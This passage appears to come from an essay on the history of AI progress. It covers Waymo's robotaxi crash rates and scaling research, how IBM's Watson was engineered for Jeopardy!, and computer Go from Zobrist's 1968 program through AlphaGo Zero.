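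Crash rates are a better measure, but they also take work to calculate and compare. The IIHS researchers examined 736 crashes on public roads from 2021 to 2024 with automation engaged, and judged only 22% serious enough that an ordinary driver would probably have reported them to the police. The researchers could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because companies don't have to publish their mileage and no other company did.

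### Waymo's growth and safety record

Waymo's weekly rides grew 25-fold in about two years, from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. They then roughly doubled over the next nineteen months, to more than half a million in November 2026, as Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* for Fortune. Rides did not reach the million a week that the eWeek article calculated the earlier growth rate would bring by early 2026.

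Driverless mileage has also risen steeply. Waymo's total rose from 96 million miles in June 2025 to 127 million in September (CleanTechnica, *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, 2025), 220 million in March 2026 (Waymo, 2026) and 271 million by June 2026. That is about 31 million miles in the third quarter of 2025 and about 51 million in the second quarter of 2026. These figures measure the growth of a business, which depends on permits, vehicles and money as well as on how well the software drives.

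For the whole period to June 2026, Waymo gives the following crash rates per million miles.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row is based on about three crashes, compared with the roughly 58 that human drivers would have had over the same distance. Using only 50 million miles, IIHS independently found 81% fewer injury crashes, which is close to Waymo's own figure. The reduction was smaller for all crashes that people would normally report to the police, at 68% overall and 35% in San Francisco.

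The comparison covers only surface streets in five urban areas without much snow, and the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers. It does not report fatal crashes separately, because even 271 million miles are too few to detect a difference. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology whom Sataua interviewed, adds that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so results from earlier miles may not apply to its current cars. These limitations do not make it likely that the large reduction in injuries is an illusion, but they restrict the result to the places and roads where Waymo has driven most.

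Freeways are outside that range. Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025. It paused them nationwide in May 2026 after trouble with construction zones, and brought them back gradually from late July. On 5 November three of its cars entered an active construction closure near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. In a separate incident, a car tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Nobody was hurt, but California barred driverless Waymos from its freeways on 11 November, and the company then paused freeway rides everywhere. Dickmanns's team had already listed construction sites as a weakness after the 1995 drive, because a black-and-white camera could not tell temporary yellow lines from the usual white ones.

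Waymo's paid rides make it possible to test Yudkowsky's remark. He is right that 99% is not enough for a car with nobody to take over, and Navlab 5's 98% in 1995 did not lead to a taxi service. But partly capable systems had economic value well before 2020. Navlab 5's two researchers founded a company that sold a version of their program to warn drivers drifting out of their lane, and many carmakers now sell systems that steer and control speed while a human watches.

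Yudkowsky qualified his remark by saying that cars that were 99% complete could bring large gains in new, fenced cities with no other cars on the road. Waymo restricted the task more cheaply. It chose its cities, kept to roads it had mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026), and employed remote staff to advise cars that meet something confusing. Its cars drive in ordinary traffic and are far better than 99% on any reasonable count. Yudkowsky's remark therefore holds for a car that must cope alone and everywhere, but he underestimated what a company can sell by restricting the task and providing help.

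### How driving models improve with compute

Waymo's researchers have also studied whether more compute brings steady gains. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained 84 neural networks to predict the movements of cars, pedestrians and cyclists. Each network was given five seconds of traffic and predicted the next eleven. The training data came from 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's human safety drivers, and the largest networks used more than a hundred times the training compute of the smallest.

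Prediction error fell smoothly as compute rose, along a curve of the form

L(C) = aC^b + L∞

where C is training compute, b is negative, and L∞ is an error that remains however much compute is used. To make the best use of ten times the compute, a developer should make the network about 4.3 times as large and train it on about 2.8 times as many examples. At equal compute, the best driving network was only about a fiftieth of the size of the best language model, which makes it easier to run in a car. Extra compute at the time of use helped too. A small network that generated many possible futures could rival a larger one, up to a point.

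A network that predicts better may not drive better, because small errors can build up once a car acts on its own predictions. The team therefore let the networks drive in 30-second simulations and counted a failure when the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than a human driver had. Failures also fell steadily as training compute increased, with no sign, within the range studied, of a threshold at which the networks suddenly learned to drive.

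The researchers caution that two orders of magnitude are too few to establish a law, and the curve was already flattening, perhaps because their data were limited. Their failure count also mixes collisions with driving that was merely too timid or too bold, so it can't be converted into injuries per million miles. The training data included construction zones and road closures, but an average over all scenes doesn't show how much additional compute helped in those scenes.

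## The engineering record of IBM's Watson, 2006 to 2011

Of the four cases, Watson has the clearest record of gradual improvement. Its developers had thousands of clues from old Jeopardy! games, with the answers, which gave them a test that stayed nearly the same from year to year, something developers of self-driving cars lacked. They ran successive versions of the system on clues they had never looked at and published the results.

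### Question answering before Watson

A question-answering system takes a question in ordinary language and returns an answer instead of a list of documents. In the early 2000s such systems competed at TREC, the Text Retrieval Conference, a series of evaluations run by the US government. A four-person team developed IBM's entry, PIQUANT, over six years. It ranked among the best three to five systems but answered only about a third of the TREC questions correctly, according to Ferrucci and colleagues.

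Jeopardy! was much harder. TREC questions were simply worded, and the systems had a week to answer 500 of them and could search the web. A Jeopardy! contestant has about three seconds per clue, and IBM's machine had to play without an internet connection. The team spent four weeks adapting PIQUANT, then tested it on 500 randomly chosen clues, and it got 13% right. Even on the 5% of clues where its confidence was highest, it got only 47% right. OpenEphyra, a system from Carnegie Mellon University, had correctly answered 45% of one year's TREC questions but less than 15% of the Jeopardy! clues. The team estimated that to compete with champions, a system would have to answer about 70% of clues and get more than 80% of those answers right.

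These baselines make the starting point look somewhat worse than it was, because the team deliberately put little work into them. But after a feasibility study at the end of 2006, the researchers spent many months adding methods from the published literature to the usual design, with no significant effect on either Jeopardy! clues or TREC questions. In the last quarter of 2007 they adopted a new design, DeepQA.

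### How DeepQA answered a clue

The clues asked for too many types of answer for database lookup to work. In a sample of 20,000 clues, the team found 2,500 different words for the type of answer wanted, such as "country" or "maneuver", and the 200 most common covered less than half of the clues. Watson could find the answer directly in a database for fewer than 2% of clues. For the rest, it had to collect possible answers from ordinary text and weigh the evidence for each.

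The system first analyses a clue's grammar and finds its focus, the part that the answer should replace. In one of the paper's examples, "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974", the focus is "He", so the answer is probably a man. The system also picks out relations, such as who pardoned whom, and checks whether the clue is a puzzle or should be split into simpler questions.

Next, several search engines go through a stored library of encyclopedias, dictionaries, news articles and literary works. The system extracts several hundred candidate answers from the results, including Richard Nixon in this case. The list is long because later steps can discard a wrong candidate but cannot add a missing one. The right answer was among the top 250 candidates for about 85% of clues. A quick filter then cuts the list to roughly 100.

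For each remaining candidate, the system searches again with the candidate's name added to the words of the clue. For Nixon, it finds the sentence "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974". More than 50 scorers, programs that each assess one kind of evidence, then rate the candidates. One scorer counts the words that the sentence shares with the clue and gives rare words more weight. Another looks for long matching sequences, such as the date. Both rate Gerald Ford almost as highly as Nixon, since the sentence contains both names. A third scorer compares grammatical structure and rates Nixon higher, because he received the pardon.

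Other clues depended on other scorers. For a clue about a man who became a tax collector in Andalusia in 1594, the two leading candidates were Cervantes and Thoreau, and a scorer that compares dates ruled out Thoreau, who was born in 1817. When a clue asked which country shares Chile's longest land border, simple search favoured Bolivia because its border dispute with Chile had often been in the news, but geographical evidence put Argentina ahead.

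The system then merges different names for the same thing, such as "Abraham Lincoln" and "Honest Abe", so that their evidence counts together. Finally, it combines the scores into a confidence, the estimated probability that an answer is right. Machine learning on old clues with known answers determined each score's weight.

Confidence decides whether to buzz, that is, to press the button for the right to answer. A right answer earns the clue's dollar value D and a wrong one loses the same amount, so with confidence c the average gain is

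cD − (1 − c)D = (2c − 1)D

This is positive whenever c is above 50%. But if a contestant stays silent, an opponent may take the money. Tesauro, Gondek and colleagues (2014), in *Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!*, calculated that early in a game, an average human contestant should therefore buzz once their confidence reaches about 43%. If both opponents have answered wrongly, the threshold returns to 50%. Near the end of a game, Watson calculated its own threshold by simulating the remaining clues many times from the current scores.

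### The precision chart

The central chart in the 2010 paper by Ferrucci and colleagues plots precision against the share of clues answered, with one curve for each version of the system. Each curve starts at the left with the clues on which the system was most confident, and precision usually falls as the system answers more clues. Dots behind the curves show the winners of nearly 2,000 past games, one dot per game. They are centred on 40 to 50% of clues answered and 85 to 95% precision.

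PIQUANT's curve lies far below the cloud. Above it are seven versions of DeepQA, dated from December 2007 to April 2010, and the later ones run through the cloud. The papers state these values in words:

| System | Precision when answering 70% of clues | Precision when answering all clues |
|---|---|---|
| PIQUANT (baseline) | – | 13% |
| DeepQA, September 2008 | – | above 50% |
| DeepQA, end of 2008 | about 70% | – |
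| DeepQA, 2010 | about 85% | – |
| Final Watson system | – | 71.1% |

*Tools and Methods for Building Watson* (Brown, Epstein and colleagues, 2013) describes the test on 3,508 unseen clues that produced the figure for the final system. As precision rose from 70% to 85%, the surplus of right answers over wrong ones grew from 28 to about 49 per 100 clues. The system of late 2008 would have answered 49 correctly and 21 wrongly, and the 2010 system about 60 correctly and 10 wrongly.

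Ferrucci and colleagues describe progress as "incremental but steady" after some early jumps, and as slowing by 2010, when the remaining errors were either very hard or specific to a few clues. In the early jumps, precision over all clues rose from 13% to more than 50% within about a year of the new design. Part of that rise came from the weak baseline, since PIQUANT had been built for a different kind of question, the kind used at TREC. In 2008 DeepQA at first answered only about 35% of TREC questions correctly, but more than 60% after a few weeks of adaptation, while PIQUANT and OpenEphyra had both stayed below 50%. DeepQA was therefore clearly better than the earlier systems on TREC questions, but by much less than the roughly fourfold gain on clues.

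The comparison overstates Watson's ability relative to that of human winners. The dots count only the clues that a winner answered before two opponents did, whereas Watson's curves are calculated as if it had no opponents. Tesauro and colleagues estimated how often people try to answer, whether or not they get the chance, which allows a fairer comparison.

| Player | Clues the player tries to answer | Precision | Right answers per 100 clues without competition |
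|---|---|---|---|
| Average contestants | 61% | 87% | 53 |
| Watson, 2010 | 70% | about 85% | about 60 |
| The 100 most successful players | 80% | 89% | 71 |
| The ten most successful players | 85.5% | 91.5% | 78 |

On this estimate, the Watson of 2010 could answer more clues than an average contestant but fewer than a champion. The final system would have got 71 out of 100 clues right if it had answered every one, even when it was guessing. That roughly matched the hundred best players, but probably not Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter.

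### Many small improvements

The team looked for errors, estimated how many clues a repair could affect, and built the repair only if the number was large enough. One clue asked what a 1918 *New York Times* headline had announced the end of, with an exclamation point. An early version of Watson answered "a sentence" instead of "World War I", and this error was one reason the team improved how the system handled dates. When a clue contained both "his" and "her", the system could also mistake which of the two the clue was asking about. The team left this problem alone because a count showed that such clues were extremely rare.

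Brown and colleagues measured each part's contribution by removing it. Removing all 50 evidence scorers lowered the final system's accuracy from 71.1% to 50.0%, but removing any single scorer lowered it by less than one percentage point. The 16 scorers that checked whether a candidate was the right type of answer together added nearly 5 points, but the best of them added 3 on its own, because their work overlapped. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a single discovery made Watson possible. DeepQA's framework for combining the parts was a new idea of a kind, but its benefits came over three years of additions.

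Finding out which additions worked also took a great deal of computation. By 2010 the team had run more than 5,500 experiments, averaging about 2,000 processor-hours each, which would have taken more than 1,200 years on a single processor.

### From two hours to a few seconds

At the end of 2008 Watson was still too slow to play Jeopardy! It took up to two hours to answer a clue on one processor. Brown and colleagues give an average of 20 to 30 minutes for the mature system.

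The work was easy to divide because many processors could examine different candidates and pieces of evidence at the same time. IBM spread it over about 2,500 processor cores and cut the time from two hours to between three and five seconds. *Engineering Challenges in Building Watson*, a set of slides by team member Welty, gives about two seconds on 3,000 cores. Two hours divided by 3,000 is 2.4 seconds, so parallel hardware accounts for nearly all of the speedup, though more efficient software also helped.

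Faster hardware did not make Watson's answers more accurate, but it meant Watson could answer quickly enough to compete. Judged by whether it could play, Watson showed no progress until 2009, although its precision had been rising since 2007. The public had little chance to see this progress earlier, because IBM did not reveal the details of the project until 27 April 2009, as Ferrucci and colleagues recalled at a workshop in Tokyo.

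### Practice games

Before the television match, Watson played 128 practice games against former contestants in a replica of the studio. The clues came from episodes that the producers had recorded but not yet broadcast, so no player could have seen them.

In the first series, from October 2009 to March 2010, Watson played typical contestants and won 47 of 73 games, or 64%. In the second series, in autumn 2010, it played contestants who had reached at least the semi-finals of the show's annual Tournament of Champions, and won 39 of 55, or 71%. Three equally good players would each win about a third of their games.

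The difference between 64% and 71% could be due to chance with so few games, but the second set of opponents was much stronger, so Watson must have improved. Both its answers and its tactics were better. In the first series, its only advanced strategy was for betting on the final clue. By the second, it also calculated where the Daily Doubles were likely to be and how much to bet on them. These are hidden clues on which only one player may bet and answer. The share of its wins in which no opponent could catch up on the final clue rose from 45% to 77%.

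The practice results also show how uncertain the televised match was. Watson had lost three games in ten to champions, most of whom were less successful than Jennings and Rutter.

### The televised match and the buzzer

The match had two games, shown over three evenings in February 2011. After the first evening Watson and Rutter were level at $5,000, with Jennings on $2,000. Watson finished the first game with $35,734, against $10,400 for Rutter and $4,800 for Jennings, despite answering "Toronto" to the last clue, in the category US cities. Its confidence in that answer was very low, and it had bet only $947.

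Watson finished the match more than $50,000 ahead of Jennings, but the second game was closer than that margin suggests. IBM's researchers acknowledged that if Jennings had won one more Daily Double late in the game, the result might have depended on the final clue (Markoff, 2011, *Computer Wins on 'Jeopardy!'*, *New York Times*).

Many viewers thought that Watson had won because it buzzed faster. Players may buzz only after the host finishes reading and a light comes on, and anyone who presses too early is locked out for a fraction of a second. IEEE Spectrum's *Watson AI Crushes Humans in Second Round of Jeopardy* explains that Watson received each clue as a text file when it appeared on the screen. Watson also received an electronic signal when the light came on, and a mechanical finger could then press the button within about ten milliseconds. In CBS News' *Watson Has Unfair Computer Advantage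 on "Jeopardy"*, a former contestant objected that a person, who has to send a signal from brain to hand, cannot compete with that.

The team replied that the best human players anticipate the light instead of waiting for it. Jennings and Rutter sometimes buzzed this way with practically no delay, which Watson could not do. Watson was also slower when its confidence was low. Both men said Watson's speed was not necessarily unfair, and Rutter pointed out that he had beaten it to the buzzer a couple of times.

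The team's own estimates nevertheless support much of the objection. Tesauro and colleagues estimated that when all three players tried to buzz, Watson would buzz in first about 80% of the time against average contestants, 73% against champions and 70% against players of Jennings's and Rutter's class. With equal reflexes, it would have been first a third of the time. Against players of that class, Watson could expect to be first on about 21 of 30 clues that all three wanted to answer, instead of ten. Markoff reports that it was first on 24 of 30 clues in one round. In a short demonstration match in January, every response was correct and timing decided the result, according to Scientific American's *Oh, the humanity*. Watson won with $4,400 to Jennings's $3,400.

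Speed helped Watson only because its answers were usually right. A machine with PIQUANT's 13% precision that buzzed first on all 30 clues would have got about four right and 26 wrong, and lost heavily. The most likely explanation for Watson's win is that it could answer slightly fewer clues than its opponents but was faster on the many clues that all three could answer. This weakens the match as evidence that a computer had overtaken the best human players at answering questions. It does not affect the precision chart, because the tests behind the chart involved no buzzer.

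### After the match

IBM turned to medicine, and Markoff reported plans for an assistant that doctors could question, perhaps within 18 months. Ferrucci wanted a system that would work with doctors, ask for missing information and show the documents behind its suggestions, none of which the quiz had required. According to the encyclopedia article *IBM Watson*, IBM announced the first commercial product in February 2013, for decisions about lung cancer treatment at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer centre in New York. In January 2022, IBM agreed to sell the main assets of its Watson Health division to the investment firm Francisco Partners.

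The large language models in wide use since 2023 can answer many general-knowledge questions directly from what they learned in training, without a separate search for candidates and evidence. Later progress on such questions did not come from adding more scorers to DeepQA.

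## The engineering record of computer Go, from 1968 to AlphaGo Zero

Deep Blue and Watson were each the work of one team that kept its own records. The evidence for Go comes from many programs over almost fifty years, mainly from handicap games against people and ranks on internet servers. Of the four cases, Go shows the clearest plateau and also the fastest improvement at the end.

### Hand-written knowledge, 1968 to 2006

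Albert Zobrist wrote what was probably the first Go program in 1968, as part of a thesis on pattern recognition. It used an "influence function" to estimate which player controlled each part of the board, and could just beat a beginner, according to the British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs*. Walter Reitman and Bruce Wilcox began Interim.2 in 1972, and by 1978 it had beaten a 22 kyu player. Handtalk's games against trainee professionals in 1997 put it at about 6 kyu. These results suggest that programs improved slowly, by about 16 grades in 19 years.

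The 6 kyu figure for Handtalk is generous, though, because the trainees hardly knew the program. In 1998 Jean-loup Gailly, an amateur 5 kyu, gave Handtalk 20 stones and won. The same method would rate Handtalk at 25 kyu based on this result. Gailly had spent many games finding its weaknesses, and according to computer-go.info, his commercial copy may also have been weaker than the tournament version. But Müller notes in *Computer Go Game Records* that a professional, Janice Kim, also beat Handtalk in 1997 while giving it 25 stones. The programs of this period relied on rules and patterns written by their programmers, and a player who found a gap in the rules could exploit it repeatedly.

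Go programs improved little between 1997 and 2006. The Many Faces of Go, one of the strongest programs of the older type, ranked at 6 kyu on KGS, an internet server where people and programs play for grades. In August 2006 Charles Matthews, a 3 dan player, told the Taipei Times (2006) that progress had come in "rather small increments". He said the top programs had been about 8 kyu and might have "crept up" to 7 kyu. These grades come from different scales, so they can't be compared exactly. Prize money did not help much either. From 1987 the Ing Foundation of Taiwan offered prizes of up to 40 million Taiwanese dollars, more than US$1 million, for a program that could beat trainee professionals. When it ended its sponsorship after the 2001 tournament, programs had won only the prizes for games with 11 or more handicap stones.

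One reason for the plateau, according to the British Go Association, was that the best Go programs used methods that gained little or nothing from faster processors. Processor speed was still doubling every two years, and chess programmers could expect about 200 Elo points from every tenfold increase in speed.

### Why the methods of chess failed

A Go player has about 200 possible moves per turn and a game lasts about 300 turns, compared with 37 moves and 57 turns in chess, according to *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go* (Gelly and colleagues, 2012). At best, alpha-beta pruning reduces the number of moves a search must examine at each ply to about the square root of the number available, which is 6 in chess and 14 in Go. At Deep Blue's average speed of 126 million positions per second, a 12-ply search in Go would therefore take about six days.

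Judging positions was a harder problem for Go programs than the number of moves. In three minutes the same machine could still search about nine plies of Go, which would be useful if it could judge the resulting positions. In chess, a program can get a rough score by counting pieces, with a knight or bishop worth three pawns, a rook five and a queen nine. Nielsen, in *Is AlphaGo Really Such a Big Deal?*, points out that top Go players instead speak of "good shape", which is hard to turn into a formula. A player with more territory may be losing because the opponent's stones are better placed for later fights, and an early stone can decide a fight hundreds of moves later. The best scoring rules that programmers had found for Go judged positions at a beginner's level, and a deep search that relies on such a rule will reliably lead to positions that only look good.

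The mathematician I. J. Good expected this difficulty in 1965, three years before Zobrist's program, when he wrote that the principles of Go strategy were "more qualitative and mysterious than in chess".

### Monte Carlo tree search

In 2006 programmers found a method, now known as Monte Carlo tree search, that did not need a scoring rule. Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published one version of it, and Rémi Coulom's program Crazy Stone used the method to win that year's Computer Olympiad on the small 9-by-9 board.

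The program judges a position by playing the game from there to the end many times, with largely random moves for both sides. Each of these runs is called a playout. The rules determine the winner of a finished game, so no judgement is needed at that point. The position's score is the share of playouts that end in a win.

Random play helps a program judge a position because many of the errors cancel out. A program that always continued in the same way would repeat the same mistakes, and its estimate would be wrong in the same direction every time. With random moves, a position from which most reasonable continuations win gets a high score.

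The program could give every move the same number of playouts, but most of them would go to bad moves. Kocsis and Szepesvári's version chooses the next move to try by the highest value of

score(a) = W(a)/N(a) + C√(ln N / N(a))

Here N(a) is the number of playouts that began with move a, W(a) is the number of those the program won, N is the number of playouts so far, and C is a constant. The first term favours moves that have done well, and the second favours moves with few playouts, whose true value is still uncertain.

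Suppose there are only two possible moves, A and B, and C is 1. The program first tries each move once. The results below are invented.

| Playout | Score of A | Score of B | Move tried | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | – | A | Win |
| 2 | – | – | B | Loss |
| 3 | 1.83 | 0.83 | A | Win |
| 4 | 1.74 | 1.05 | A | Loss |
| 5 | 1.35 | 1.18 | A | Loss |
| 6 | 1.13 | 1.27 | B | Win |
| 7 | 1.17 | 1.45 | B | Win |

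B loses its first playout, and the program switches to A. As A's results get worse and B's remain uncertain, B's score overtakes A's, and the program tries B again. A program that chose only by win rate would never have returned to B. After seven playouts, B has won two out of three and A two out of four.

Each playout also extends the tree. The program first moves through positions it has already stored, using the formula to choose each move from the point of view of the player whose turn it is. When it reaches a position it has not stored, it adds that position to the tree and plays randomly from there. It then adds the result to the counts of every stored position it passed through. Promising lines receive more playouts and grow deeper. With enough playouts the search finds the best move, but the number required may be enormous.

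Programmers soon improved on the basic method. In Go, a move in one corner often has about the same value whatever happens in another, so when MoGo evaluated a move, it also counted playouts in which that move came later in the game. This let MoGo gather evidence about every move quickly, and it played best with C set to zero. Making the playout moves stronger could weaken the program, because less random playouts repeated the same errors.

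### From nine handicap stones to four

The new programs improved quickly. In about five years, by the time Gelly and colleagues wrote, Zen had reached 4 dan on KGS, nine grades above The Many Faces of Go. Faster hardware also helped; MoGo once ran on 800 cores of a Dutch supercomputer. In 2009, Fuego beat the 9 dan professional Zhou Junxun without a handicap on the small board, but professionals still gave programs large handicaps on the full board. The following wins come from Gelly and colleagues and from computer-go.info.

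| Date | Program | Professional opponent | Handicap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | MoGo | Kim Myungwan, 8 dan | 9 stones |
| 2008 | Crazy Stone | Aoba Kaori, 4 dan | 7 stones |
| 2009 | MoGo | Zhou Junxun, 9 dan | 7 stones |
| 2010 | Zen | Aoba Kaori, 4 dan | 6 stones |
| March 2012 | Zen | Takemiya Masaki, 9 dan | 4 stones |
| March 2014 | Crazy Stone | Yoda Norimoto, 9 dan | 4 stones |
| March 2015 | DolBaram | Cho Chikun, 9 dan | 4 stones |
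| March 2016 | Zen | Kobayashi Koichi, 9 dan | 3 stones |

The handicap fell by five stones in four years and then by one in the next four. These results come from single games, and the programs lost many others. For example, Yoda beat Zen at four stones on the day he lost to Crazy Stone. The British Go Association says it is unclear how seriously the professionals took such exhibitions. It also reports a three-stone win over a top professional in June 2013, but computer-go.info lists only a server rank for that opponent.

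Other evidence suggests a slowdown. Zen reached 6 dan in fast games on KGS in 2012, and Brundage (2016), in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, notes that the highest ranks on the server then rose more slowly. In 2014 Crazy Stone lost 3–1 to Franz-Josef Dickhut, a German amateur 6 dan, in a match without a handicap. Zen lost to him by the same score in October 2015, the month in which AlphaGo beat Fan Hui.

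### Neural networks before AlphaGo

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. Training changes these values in many small steps until the outputs fit a set of examples. From 2014, several groups trained networks to predict the next move in games between strong players. In 2015 Chris Maddison, Aja Huang, Ilya Sutskever and David Silver presented a network that predicted about 55% of expert moves. Silver and colleagues reported in their 2016 paper on AlphaGo that the best result from other research groups was 44.4%. Without search, these networks played poorly. The best of them won 11% of its games against Pachi, an open-source program ranked 2 dan on KGS.

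Combining a network with Monte Carlo tree search worked much better. Yuandong Tian and Yan Zhu did this at Facebook in darkforest, whose strongest version reached a solid 5 dan on KGS, two or three grades higher than a few months earlier. In January 2016 Zen19X, an experimental version of Zen, briefly ranked at 7 dan, reportedly also because of neural networks. Brundage points out that DeepMind's comparison of AlphaGo with other programs left out both, so it somewhat exaggerated AlphaGo's lead.

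Zen and darkforest were still much weaker than AlphaGo. On 23 March 2016, eight days after AlphaGo finished its match with Lee Sedol, they each played Kobayashi with three handicap stones. Zen won and darkforest lost. Neural networks had ended the slowdown before anyone outside DeepMind knew of AlphaGo, but other programs using them had not yet reached professional level.

### How AlphaGo chose a move

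AlphaGo's policy network takes a position and gives each legal move a probability. DeepMind first trained it to predict the moves of strong amateurs, using about 30 million positions from 160,000 KGS games, and it reached an accuracy of 57.0%. The network then played about 1.3 million games against earlier versions of itself, and training made the winner's moves more likely and the loser's less likely. The resulting network beat the one trained only on amateur games in more than 80% of games. Without search, it won 85% of its games against Pachi, which ran 100,000 playouts per move.

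The value network takes a position and estimates the result, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. Go programmers had lacked such a scoring rule for almost fifty years. DeepMind's first attempt failed because the network, trained on human games, memorised their results. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training games but 0.37 on new ones. Successive positions in a game differ by only one stone and share the same result, so they contain much less information than the same number of positions from separate games. When the team instead took each training position from a separate self-play game, the error was 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones.

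A tree search combined the networks. It resembled the earlier Monte Carlo method but chose the next move to examine by a different formula:

score(a) = Q(a) + cP(a)√N / (1 + N(a))

Q(a) is the average result so far after move a, P(a) is the probability the policy network gives that move, N(a) and N are visit counts as before, and c is a constant. The policy network directs the search from the start. If it gives one move a probability of 40% and another 1%, the first move's initial bonus is forty times as large, and the search would have to visit that move 39 times before its bonus fell to the level of the second's.

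AlphaGo evaluated each new position in its search by averaging the value network's estimate, v, with the result, z, of a fast playout to the end of the game, which was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. If the network slightly favoured AlphaGo, with v = 0.2, but the playout ended in a loss, the position scored −0.4. Playouts used a much simpler policy that predicted 24.2% of expert moves but took 2 microseconds per move instead of 3 milliseconds. After the search, AlphaGo played the move it had visited most often.

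To the team's surprise, the search worked better with the policy network trained only on human games than with the stronger one improved by self-play. DeepMind's explanation was that people choose from a wide range of promising moves, while self-play concentrates the network on a single best move. The stronger network was still useful for playing the games that trained the value network.

Most of these parts had predecessors.

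| Part | Earlier programs | AlphaGo |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Monte Carlo tree search, from 2006 | Same basic method, guided by the policy network |
| Suggesting moves | Learned patterns, then networks with up to about 55% accuracy | An improved network with 57.0% accuracy |
| Judging positions | Playouts; learned scoring rules of weak amateur strength | Value network and playouts combined |
| Self-play | Used to train simpler scoring rules | Used to train both large networks |

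The value network was the largest change, because no earlier program had a scoring rule good enough to compete with playouts. The policy network was also improved, and the search combined the parts in a new way.

Commentators judged the size of this step differently. Nielsen considers AlphaGo "much more radical" than Deep Blue, because people largely wrote the scoring function that Deep Blue used in its search, while AlphaGo learned its own. Deep Blue also examined thousands of times more positions than AlphaGo did. Brundage, writing just before the match with Lee Sedol, stressed that AlphaGo still used some hand-written features and that its training methods came from researchers with long experience of computer Go. These views are compatible because specialists can build a system that learns.

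### Fan Hui, Lee Sedol and Ke Jie

Fan Hui, a 2 dan professional, had beaten MoGo 2–1 on the small board in 2009. He lost all five formal games to AlphaGo between 5 and 9 October 2015, but won two of five faster, informal games, which both sides had agreed beforehand would not count. AlphaGo's eight wins in the ten games correspond to a lead of about 240 Elo points, which is clear but smaller than 5–0 suggests.

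Lee Sedol was a far stronger opponent, and DeepMind had five months to improve the program. The team made the networks larger and trained them for longer. They trained the value network on fast games that the full program, including its search, played against itself, instead of games between policy networks without search. They repeated this several times, so each value network helped produce better games for training the next. AlphaGo beat Lee 4–1 in Seoul between 9 and 15 March 2016.

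The best-known move of the match was the 37th of the second game. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, recalls that professional commentators at first thought it was a mistake, but that about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place. Hassabis, who leads DeepMind, takes the move as a sign that the program could go beyond imitating people. The match score is better evidence of the program's strength than this one move.

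In January 2017 a new version, AlphaGo Master, played top professionals on internet servers and won all 60 games. This record suggests an expected score above 95% against these opponents, which corresponds to a lead of more than 500 Elo points. The short time limits may have favoured the computer, but from 23 to 27 May it also beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, 3–0 in slower games.

Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, is more cautious about drawing conclusions from three games and uses a different argument to date superhuman play to 2017. In October of that year, DeepMind announced a version that had beaten the May version in 89 of 100 games. If the May version could win more than 11% of its games against Ke Jie, the October version should win more than half. That condition is easy to accept because the May version had beaten him 3–0.

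### AlphaGo Zero

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) described the October version, AlphaGo Zero. It learned without human games and used no playouts. A single network replaced the two earlier ones, giving a probability for each move and an estimate of the winner. DeepMind supplied the rules, the grid of the board and the fact that rotated or reflected positions are equivalent, but no Go strategy.

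The network began with random values. For every move in a self-play game, the program ran a search of 1,600 visits, which usually found better moves than the network alone. DeepMind then trained the network to match the search. If the network had given a move a probability of 30% but the search spent 70% of its visits on it, training pushed the network towards 70%. As the network improved, the search became stronger and produced better examples for further training.

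In mathematical terms, training reduced the quantity

l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) ln p(a) + c‖θ‖²

The first term is small when the network's estimate v is close to the actual result z. The second is smallest when the network's probabilities p(a) match the shares of visits π(a). The third keeps the network's adjustable values θ from growing too large, which helps prevent the network from memorising its training games.

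After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero overtook the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. After 72 hours and 4.9 million self-play games, it beat that version 100–0, using 4 of Google's neural-network chips while its opponent used 48. A version of AlphaGo Zero with a larger network, trained for 40 days, beat AlphaGo Master 89–11.

Training on human games helped at first, but self-play produced a stronger program. DeepMind trained a network identical to AlphaGo Zero's on human games. It was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught AlphaGo Zero beat it within the first 24 hours of training. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered standard corner sequences and later preferred new ones. It was slow to learn ladders, long capturing sequences that human beginners learn early.

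| Version | Main result | Elo rating in DeepMind's tests |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | 5–0 against Fan Hui, October 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 4–1 against Lee Sedol, March 2016 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | 60–0 online, January 2017; 3–0 against Ke Jie, May 2017 | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | 89–11 against Master, announced October 2017 | 5,185 |

The ratings are based mainly on games between programs, so the gain of 2,041 points doesn't directly measure improvement against human players. The largest advance, more than 1,100 points, came after the match with Lee Sedol, when most of the public had already seen the breakthrough.

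Silver and colleagues report that AlphaGo Zero's strength rose smoothly throughout training. The program went from random moves to superhuman play in days, so its progress looks gradual when plotted in training hours but almost vertical when plotted in calendar years.

### A new entrant with experienced researchers

Success was easier to foresee from the public record in the other three cases than in Go. Deep Thought beat a grandmaster nine years before Deep Blue beat Kasparov, cars drove themselves along motorways decades before Waymo's taxis, and Watson's team measured three years of steady gains. AlphaGo first beat a professional in October 2015, and fifteen months later top professionals failed to win any of 60 games against it.

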